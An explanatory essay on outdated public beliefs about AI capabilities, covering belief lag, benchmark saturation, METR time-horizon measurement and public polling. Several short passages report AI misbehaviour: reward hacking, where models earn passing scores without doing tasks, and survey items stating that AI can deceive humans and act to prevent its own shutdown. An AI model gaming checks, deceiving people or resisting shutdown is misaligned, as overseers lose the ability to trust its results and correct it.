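# Outdated public beliefs about what AI can do, and their effect on oversight

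## What does it mean for beliefs about AI to be out of date?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people used to think required human thought, such as translating, writing programs or proving theorems. Many of the best-known systems are large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Companies offer them to the public as chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems improve within months, but beliefs about them may well change more slowly, since many people know AI from something they tried or read about a year or two ago. If so, part of the public argument about AI, including how to regulate it, concerns systems that are no longer the best ones.

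Whether this happens on any scale, and whether it does harm, are empirical questions that require a few definitions. A *mental model* is the working picture a person uses to predict what a system will do. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes but would never ask it about tax has one, even if they couldn't put it into words. People can also have one without ever using the technology. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), a study of how people judge machine reasoning, describes the public's understanding of AI as broad but often superficial, and shaped in large part by the media. A *capability belief* is a narrower belief that AI can or cannot do a stated task, now or by a stated date. "Chatbots can't add up a column of figures" is an example, but "computers are stupid" doesn't qualify because it doesn't specify a task.

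*Capability* here means what a system can do when used competently, which may be much more than most users get from it. The *frontier* is the set of most capable AI systems existing at a given date, including any that their makers have not released. The products people use can be much less capable than the frontier. In April the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the company's best, and that its knowledge stopped at April 2024. He thought this would surprise people, because they naturally assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one. Willison was building on a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that voice mode fumbles very simple questions while the same company's top paid coding tool works alone for an hour on a hard programming job. People who judged AI that spring by talking to it were using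 a model about two years old and had no obvious way of knowing that.

### Belief lag

*Belief lag* is the time between a belief about AI's capabilities becoming false and its holder giving it up. One recent case has unusually clear dates. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Suppose a reader believed that AI couldn't prove it. If they dropped that belief on 23 November after seeing Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026), their lag was three days. If they first heard of the proof from Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* on 4 December, their lag was two weeks. If they still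 hold the belief, their lag is still growing.

Those figures count from the announcement, though, and the definition counts from the moment the belief became false. Claude and Alpöge must have had the proof before they announced it. Write F for the date the belief became false, P for the date public evidence appeared and D for the date the holder drops it. Then

lag = D − F = (P − F) + (D − P).

Only the gap from P to D can come from inattention. The gap from F to P comes from secrecy or from the time it takes to check a result and write it up, so reading more diligently can't shorten it. It still counts as lag because the frontier includes unreleased systems, and it may matter more for anyone trying to oversee the companies that build them.

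Lag is harder to measure than to define. A single poll can count the people who hold a false belief, but to work out how far behind they are, we also need to know when the belief became false. That date would be fairly easy to find for the belief that AI can't prove the Riemann hypothesis, to within the weeks between a proof and its publication. It is harder to find for most beliefs of the form "AI can't do X" because they are too vague.

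### What "AI can't do X" leaves open

A claim like "AI can't do mathematics" is neither definitely true nor definitely false until the speaker specifies which system they mean, at what date, how reliably it must do the task, and whether "can't" means "not yet" or "never". This claim was a respectable opinion within the last few years, and people still make it.

Whether a belief about AI is out of date depends first on which system it is about. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a paper on the use of language models in emergencies, argues that "AI" has become a catchall that makes very different programs sound as if they have the same abilities and problems. In mathematics the differences are large. A pocket calculator multiplies perfectly and does nothing else. A language model working alone differs both from a calculator and from a language model with a calculator or proof-checking program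 attached. In *Math is hard* (2023), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argued that they don't understand multiplication. He was judging language models working alone, and his standard was a perfect score. He discussed an experiment in which ChatGPT got about 5% of five-digit multiplications right without a calculator, while a smaller model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples reached about 85%. Marcus objected that even the smaller model imitated examples close to the ones it had seen and would "never, ever" arrive at the general procedure a calculator follows, though he added that some kind of hybrid might well work.

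The 5% figure describes a 2023 product. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which human experts had already worked through. A proof of the full hypothesis followed a month later, as roughly 17 million lines of code with no explanatory paper. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that two organisations responsible for proof-checking software and its library of mathematics endorsed it the next day. Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Anyone who now says "AI can't do mathematics" based on the 2023 multiplication scores is therefore out of date, at least about what a frontier system can do with an expert's help. The proof doesn't test Marcus's narrower claim, which is about unaided models and exact multiplication,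 but a headline like "Math is hard" leaves most readers with the broader, outdated one.

The apparent contradictions in this subject tend to come from reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, put 544 easy questions, grouped in families of four close variants, to 18 models, six times each. It estimated the chance that a model answers a question correctly on a single try, and the chance that it answers all four variants correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on the first measure and averaged 85.8% on the second.

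If mistakes fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The real figure is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster on particular questions. Many of these involve looking at pictures, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them, and visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Only three of the 136 families test plain arithmetic. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model on a panel had already got wrong, so the exam focuses on known weak spots and is a poor guide to how models do on easy questions in general. People scored 90.8% with one try at the first question in each family.

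These models usually get easy tasks right, but not every time. How much that matters depends on the job. A mathematician with a proof checker needs only one success and can discard a thousand failures, while a payroll office needs the right answer every month. This is part of why a system can contribute to a famous proof and still miscount mugs. Doing some hard tasks well while failing at some easy ones is called *uneven capability*. Because of it, a video of a chatbot making an obvious mistake can be genuine and still be poor evidence of what the most advanced systems can do.

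Some claims that AI cannot do something mean "not yet", and others mean "never". Mathematics has some permanent limits. Gödel's theorem of 1931 shows that any sufficiently powerful logical system, if it is consistent, contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The mathematician Alan Turing similarly showed that any given computer will answer some questions wrongly or not at all (Turing 1950). No single machine will ever settle every mathematical question, but that gives no reason to think that any particular famous problem is out of reach. Turing replied to those who took comfort from the result that nobody had proved the human mind free of such limits. He added that a person who finds a question one machine cannot answer correctly has not beaten all machines, since there might be "other machines cleverer again".

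Most claims that AI will never do a particular task are not backed by a theorem. Each day that machines fail at the task seems to confirm the claim, until a machine succeeds. Strictly speaking, a claim refuted this way was false all along, whereas a claim that AI can't do the task yet would have been true until that day. It still makes sense to measure the lag in people's beliefs from the date a system first did the task.

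A belief that AI cannot do X can be out of date only if X is a task somebody could check. In the survey behind *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 74% of the public but only 32% of people who work on language technology strongly believed that AI systems are incapable of creativity. This 42-point gap should not be read as a measure of ignorance, because some people think creativity requires intention, or a body and a life. No poem or picture that a machine produces is evidence for or against that view, so it cannot become out of date as AI improves.

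### What lag is not

Some people have never formed a view about what AI can do. If a pollster makes them choose between "can" and "can't", their answer will look like a belief, but they don't hold one that could be out of date.

Other people make the opposite mistake and credit AI with abilities it lacks. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), which draws on interviews with people who make consequential decisions at work, warns that they may adopt AI tools out of "faulty beliefs and overconfidence". Someone who believed in 2023 that AI could do research mathematics was wrong then, but has since become right without learning anything new. A person can also hold both kinds of false belief at once, for example that AI can't prove theorems and that it never miscounts objects in a photograph.

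Whether people like AI is a separate question from whether their beliefs about it are up to date. An illustrator who loathes image generators may follow every release because she loses commissions to them. An enthusiast may chat every day with a two-year-old model without knowing what current models can do. A survey of how people feel about AI is therefore weak evidence of whether their information is current.

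Doubting a forecast isn't lag either. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared the forecasts with what the programs had done. The chess program Simon had helped to write had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus was well informed about the machines of the day, and he was right to doubt the deadline. A computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

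### Older arguments about what machines can't do

Dreyfus claimed that Simon's dates were wrong, but he also thought some of the obstacles could not be overcome even in principle. People had already been arguing about that for a long time.

Turing had called the sceptics' claims "arguments from various disabilities". Sceptics grant everything machines have done so far but add that "you will never be able to make one to do X". His list of Xs includes having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. He observed that people seldom offered any support for these claims, and he suspected they were generalising from the machines they had met, which were clumsy and each served one narrow purpose. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The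 comparison fairly describes a mental model based on too small a sample, in this case one limited to past machines.

Turing also approved of being more careful about which machines a claim covers. Ada Lovelace had written in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything. A century later Douglas Hartree read this as a remark about the machines "constructed or projected at the time", which left open whether later machines could. Turing agreed. His own forecast could be checked because it specified a system, a date and a standard. He predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion would imitate a person in conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

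Dreyfus also deserves some credit for specifying that he meant the digital computer. He complained that in the arguments over thinking machines "neither side defines what sort of machine it has in mind". He argued that human intelligence depends on tolerating ambiguity, and that a digital computer must have everything spelled out. In chess, whether a piece is in danger depends on the whole position, including which other pieces are in danger. He thought a program that tried to define "danger" completely would get stuck in a loop, and one that cut the definition short would play crudely. A human player makes the idea only as precise as the move requires. Dreyfus therefore judged natural-language translation wholly out of reach for digital computers, and chess, go and the harder kinds of theorem-proving mostly out of reach.

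Digital computers now do all of these. Modern systems learn patterns from examples, which is closer to what Dreyfus thought intelligence needed than the hand-written rules of 1965, but they still run on the kind of machine he ruled out. In a long essay reprinted in Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert had objected that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. Anyone could easily make the same mistake.

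AI researchers complain that once a machine can do a task, people stop counting the task as a sign of intelligence, a habit known as the *AI effect*. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it in *Machines Who Think* (2004), and Turing had noticed something like it in 1950, when he wrote that people who learn how a machine does a thing tend to find the method "rather base". Sometimes the revision is reasonable, as with chess, which turned out to need less general intelligence than people had supposed. But the habit also lets someone keep saying "machines can't really think" after each new result without noticing that what machines can do has changed.

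### From belief to oversight

Out-of-date beliefs about AI matter because they may weaken *democratic scrutiny*, meaning the questioning and control of AI developers and users by voters, legislators, regulators, courts and the press. The argument is that beliefs about AI lag behind the frontier, that the lag changes what people demand or notice, and that oversight is weaker as a result. *LLMs in the Real World* asserts something close to the first claim, that knowledge among those who buy, use and regulate language technology has consistently trailed the field, and that journalists are often poorly informed too. This is an assertion rather than a measurement, and any one of the three claims could be false even if the others are true.

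Public beliefs may lag only slightly behind what AI can do, or not at all. The public may even be ahead of experts on some questions, or its main mistake may be expecting too much of AI.

If beliefs about AI do lag behind what it can do, that may not change what people demand. Someone who distrusts AI companies or fears for their job might want the same strict rules whatever they thought the systems could do. Outdated beliefs could even increase support for restrictions, since a person who thinks AI is incompetent has good reason to want it kept out of hospitals and courts. The harm might be less visible, with people overlooking some of the ways AI is used. A voter who believes AI can't do something has no reason to ask who is using it to do that.

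Even if outdated beliefs shape what the public asks for, oversight may still work. Officials can have better sources than voters do. Legislators can also write sound rules with poor information, provided the rules depend on who is harmed and who is responsible rather than on a guess about what the system can do.

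## How far have AI capabilities moved since 2018?

To work out how long a belief has been wrong, we need dated measurements of what AI could do. For language and reasoning, a convenient starting point is GLUE, a *benchmark* (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that university and industry researchers released in April 2018. Its tasks included judging whether a film review was favourable and whether one sentence followed from another. By the middle of 2019 the best systems had passed the human score, and GLUE's makers had already published a harder benchmark called SuperGLUE. Systems passed the human score on SuperGLUE around January 2021.

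Earlier benchmarks tested reading, while MMLU used exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to high-school physics. GPT-3, the best-known language model at the time, got about 44% right, compared with 25% for guessing. GPQA's biology, physics and chemistry questions are hard for people with doctorates in the subject, and capable non-experts mostly get them wrong even with web access. The research group Epoch AI then made a more difficult test, FrontierMath, whose harder problems can take a professional mathematician hours or days. It later added research-level problems called Tier 4.

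| Benchmark | What it tests | Introduced | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Understanding short English texts | April 2018 | Mid-2019 |
| SuperGLUE | Harder reading and inference | May 2019 | About January 2021 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | September 2020 | During 2024 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | November 2023 | Late 2025 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics; Tier 4 is research-level | November 2024; Tier 4 in July 2025 | Tier 4 in September 2026 |

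*Saturation* is the point at which scores are so high that a benchmark no longer separates the best systems. It seldom has an official date, so most dates in the last column are approximate. Tier 4 is an exception. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model scored 97.6% on a revised version, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated. When the tier launched 14 months earlier, the best score was about 5%.

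Benchmark questions have gone from judging the mood of a film review to solving problems in research mathematics, but the time models take to saturate a benchmark has not steadily shortened. GLUE lasted a little over a year, MMLU about four years, and Tier 4 a little over a year. Saturation can also mislead casual readers of the scores, because a line that has flattened near 100% looks much as it would if the technology had stopped improving.

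In the autumn of 2026 AI systems settled questions that nobody had answered, as well as benchmark questions, whose answers are already known. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. If all 10,000 ran the whole time, they used about a century of agent time in total.

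The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute is about credit and does not affect the proof's validity. On 20 November, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. The same day, he and Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the infinite speeds can arise without any outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

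A single famous proof can't show how fast AI is improving, and neither can a benchmark on which top systems already score near the maximum. To compare systems across years, Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Two models that never took the same test can then be placed on the same scale, provided enough other models' results connect the tests they took. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is roughly four months of progress at that rate.

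Nobody knows what more a person could do with a model that scores five points higher on the index. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index can combine so many benchmarks because it isn't tied to any outside unit, and that this makes it harder to interpret.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures AI capability by *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure.

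METR starts by assembling tasks. The suite it used in the first half of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program checks whether the result passes.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task. Each task typically has about four attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

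Next the AI agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools the people had. METR's reviewers check suspicious runs for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a passing score from the scoring program without doing the task.

The last step is to fit a curve. If p is the chance that a model succeeds at a task of length t, METR's original method assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

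Here α reflects how able the model is, and β reflects how much its chances of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β is 0.7, that factor is about four, and a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% would have a two-hour horizon at 80%.

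A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often think it means the agent works by itself for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

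METR also measures task length by how long the work would take a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project. Someone who had worked on the code for years might finish a two-hour task much faster.

### From an hour to 27 hours

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, according to Nguyen and Fithian. The best model of March 2025 reached about an hour. By the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours, and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours soon afterwards.

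By then the suite was running out of hard tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, so a handful of results could change the estimate substantially. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described the suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning to its chart that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

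METR therefore built a new set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a headline figure of about a working week, taken from a report in The Information, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days. Faisal also notes that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so the figure is less certain than the one-hour figure from 2025.

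The most striking recent figure for 80% success is an extrapolation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) criticises forecasts that build on METR's chart. He reconstructs what they imply by converting scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons, and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September 2026. This looks too high, because a model's 80% horizon has to be shorter than its 50% horizon on the same tasks, and METR found at most 27 hours at 50% more than two months later. If the slope β were 0.7 on the new tasks, 27 hours at 50% would mean about seven hours at 80%. That is only a rough guide, since the slope could well be different.

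### A worked example of belief lag

Suppose someone decided in early 2025 that AI can't finish a software task that would take a skilled person more than an hour, and still thinks so. The 50% horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, passed an hour in about March 2025, so by November 2026 their belief is about 20 months out of date.

Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes about 4.75 doublings (log₂ 27), or one every 4.2 months. At METR's current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, there would have been about 5.6 doublings, and the horizon would now be about 47 hours. The two estimates differ partly because the one-hour figure comes from METR's original tasks and the 27-hour figure from harder ones, and the same model could score differently on each. The pace may also have changed during those 20 months. Still, this person is about five doublings behind,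 and the longest job they think AI can manage is too short by a factor of roughly 27 or more.

The 20-month lag also depends on what they mean by "can't". If they mean that AI never does the task, the belief was false before March 2025 and the lag is longer, because a model with a one-hour horizon already completes some longer tasks. If they mean that AI doesn't do it dependably, say four times in five, the belief stayed true for longer. With β at 0.7, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by two doublings, or about eight months at the average pace, which would cut the lag to about a year.

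### How much weight the curve can bear

All of this assumes that human time is a good measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's public data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They let the data determine how difficulty rises with task length, rather than assuming that each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. For most of the range, each doubling did add about the same amount. But difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30.

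A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one without improving very much, but going from 30 minutes to five hours took a much larger improvement. The two steps look the same on METR's chart because both are tenfold. When Nguyen and Fithian recalculated the horizons, several in the 2-to-15-minute range changed substantially, and some fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all 12 scores they used.

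They did not challenge the exponential trend. The growth rate can be right even if individual horizons are wrong. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time is unaffected. An error that grows with task length would not cancel in this way, and it could be affecting the longest horizons, since the longest tasks are the ones whose times are most often estimated.

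The published doubling time has changed as well. In its first paper, METR put it at about seven months for 2019 to 2024. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2023 at 4.3 months. The latest figure is 3.6 months. Progress has probably sped up, but the tasks changed too. The agreement between METR's first two suites adds little reassurance, because most of their tasks are the same. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that they share 155 tasks, out of 170 in one and 228 in the other.

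The reanalysis is fairly good news for the worked example, which starts at an hour, because the odd stretch ends at 30 minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line continues for tasks longer than those in the old suite, which went up to about 30 hours. They also cite work outside software, on understanding video and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks, in which the time a task took humans was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed.

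### Work that no program can mark

METR's tasks have always had answers that a computer can check, which suits the way companies train recent models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Scoring attempts is easy for code and mathematics, but much harder for something like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

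In November METR added some tasks of this kind. It asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers grade the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. There are still too few of these tasks to estimate a doubling time for judgment.

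In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own employees' work and found that none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's own index. Models with similar index scores can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. The models tended to settle for their first attempt, reuse existing ideas and miss important findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

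Both tests are small, and both come from organisations that study AI and may be unusually demanding. OpenAI has much more data, from the jobs its researchers give to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026, without human help, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

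Naam uses such data and similar figures from Google to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do in practice. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for comparable models and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons behind those ratios as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

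Drawing METR's curve through the two October success rates, with each placed at the geometric middle of its band, gives a rough check of the OpenAI figure. The curve crosses 80% at about 16 minutes and 50% at a little over two hours. In March, it crossed 80% at about 13 minutes and 50% at about 50 minutes. By this crude estimate, the length of job that OpenAI's agents finish half the time more than doubled in seven months, while the length they finish 80% of the time barely changed. The pace of progress therefore looks very different depending on which result is quoted.

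Naam's ratios exaggerate the gap somewhat, because they start from extrapolations that probably exceed METR's own measurements. At the same 50% success rate, METR's 27 hours is still about 12 times the roughly two hours implied by OpenAI's data, which is a very large gap. Part of it comes from differences in the tasks, since METR's have complete instructions and a clear finish, and real assignments often have neither. Some assignments may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses. And researchers may hand over harder jobs as their agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks.

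In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because the announcement describes what the system can do, not how often it succeeds on an ordinary day. People's experience of AI also depends on how much they spend on it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day, so their experience is unlike that of almost anyone with a chatbot subscription.

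### Which beliefs have expired

Three beliefs about what AI can't do are out of date. AI could answer graduate-level science questions by late 2025. It could do original mathematics by September 2026 at the latest, at least when it had plenty of computing power and a way to check proofs. It could complete programming jobs of more than an hour by around March 2025, or perhaps eight months later if the standard is 80% success.

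METR had good evidence that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, but the belief that AI slows them down is probably now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* says that newer models appear to speed them up. The size of the speedup is unclear because some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, when they expected AI to make the work faster.

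Other doubts were still justified in November 2026. Even at OpenAI, nobody could rely on an agent to finish an afternoon's research work. No model had designed an evaluation that METR wanted to use, or matched Epoch's staff on their own tasks. METR doesn't estimate time horizons at 99% success, which would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Its figures therefore can't refute the claim that AI can't be trusted to get a long job right every time.

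The claim "AI can't do my job" is still hard to judge. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score, and METR itself warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate them. But doubts that still hold should be stated with a date. At OpenAI, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so a belief based on the March figure was half a year old when the new figure came out.

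## What do people think AI can and cannot do today?

Pollsters often ask how people feel about AI but seldom ask what they think it can do. Dreksler, Law and colleagues reviewed the polling in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), using a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 2014 to 2023. They treat beliefs about AI's capabilities as a separate type of question, but warn that few surveys test what people know about AI and that most ask respondents to rate their own understanding.

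### Polls about hope and worry

In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. We can't infer from this change whether people think AI has become more capable, since someone might have come to expect more harm either because a chatbot gave them bad advice or because it did their job well.

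The big international polls also don't show which tasks people think AI can do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI, draws on an Ipsos survey of 30 countries. In 2025, 59% of respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said such products made them nervous. Both shares had risen since 2024. Another of the report's sources, a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries, found that 53% of employees trusted AI for work.

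Questions about what AI should be allowed to do don't show what people think it can do. In the summer of 2026, fewer than one in ten Americans would have let AI make the final decision on parole, loans or hiring without human supervision, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Someone could oppose letting AI decide parole cases unsupervised and still believe that it would judge them well.

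*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts for the Pew Research Center in 2024. It found that 56% of the experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. This well-known gap isn't evidence that the public has outdated beliefs about what AI can do, although it looks like it.

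The question asks for a judgement about whether AI's effect over the next 20 years will be good or bad. No benchmark result could have made either group's answer out of date, so the difference between experts and the public doesn't show that the public hasn't caught up with what AI can do. The experts also disagreed with one another. Among them, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect, and outdated knowledge of AI seems unlikely to explain that 27-point gap.

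If anything, the answers about jobs point the other way. Sixty-four percent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. People who thought AI was incompetent would have little reason to expect job losses. When Pew asked about a known flaw of existing systems, the two groups nearly agreed, with 66% of the public and 70% of the experts highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI.

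Pew drew its experts from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. They chose to work on AI, so they may be more hopeful about it than their knowledge alone would make them. The public may well have known less than the experts about what AI could do in 2024, but Pew would have had to ask about particular tasks to find out.

### The Future of Life Institute's quiz

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey that asked about particular tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for strict control of advanced AI, commissioned it. The firm questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, recruiting them by text message and from a panel, and weighted their answers to match the population.

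The survey included a quiz about 16 things AI might do. For each one, people could answer that AI can already do it, that it will be able to in two to three years, four to nine years, or ten or more years, that it never will, or that they weren't sure. These options distinguish "not yet" from "never", which a yes-or-no question can't do.

People did best on questions about everyday uses of AI and two of its supposed limits. Many correctly answered that AI can recommend films and products and translate accurately, and that it can't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. People did worst on questions about two abilities that matter for safety. Just under half knew that AI can deceive humans, and even fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

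A second survey, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), found that 41.5% of US adults held a similar belief, that generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) only does what humans tell it to do. Reward hacking, in which AI agents cheat without being told to, is a well-documented exception. METR has to check for it in its tests.

The public may be catching up on the use of AI in film and product recommendations. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which only 28% of US adults identified Netflix or Amazon recommendations as a use of AI. In a 2022 international survey, 43% still didn't know that product recommendations use AI. By 2025, this was one of the easier items in the quiz. The three surveys used different questions and different respondents, so their results don't show how fast awareness changed. But millions of people had evidently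 used these systems for years before learning that they used AI.

Bryson Gillette sorted people into three groups by their scores.

| Group | Correct answers | Share of adults | Who was in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 to 16 | 24% | 53% college-educated; 47% aged 55 or over |
| Moderate | 8 to 11 | 61% | Even gender split; racial mix close to that of all adults |
| Low | 0 to 7 | 15% | 78% without a college degree; 36% aged 18 to 34 |

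The high scorers were older than the stereotypical AI expert. Scores differed little by how often people used AI, except that low scorers were more likely than other adults to have never tried it.

Someone in the middle group, labelled "moderate", might know almost nothing about what AI can do, because guessing often produces a moderate score. If each item comes down to "can" or "can't", a person who guessed at random would get eight right on average. They would land in the moderate group 56% of the time, in the low group 40% of the time and in the high group 4% of the time. The public as a whole did better than that, since 24% scored high and only 15% scored low.

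The total also doesn't show how wrong people are. If AI can already do something, "in two to three years" is a much smaller mistake than "never". A person who gave the first answer about deception might change their mind after reading one news story.

### Answer keys go out of date too

Bryson Gillette counted "AI can't run a successful company" as a correct answer. That was reasonable in October 2025, but it may not stay correct for long, and it already depends on what counts as running a company and how much human help is allowed. Once an AI system runs a successful company, anyone who reuses the quiz with the old answer key will score people with outdated beliefs above the best-informed people on this question.

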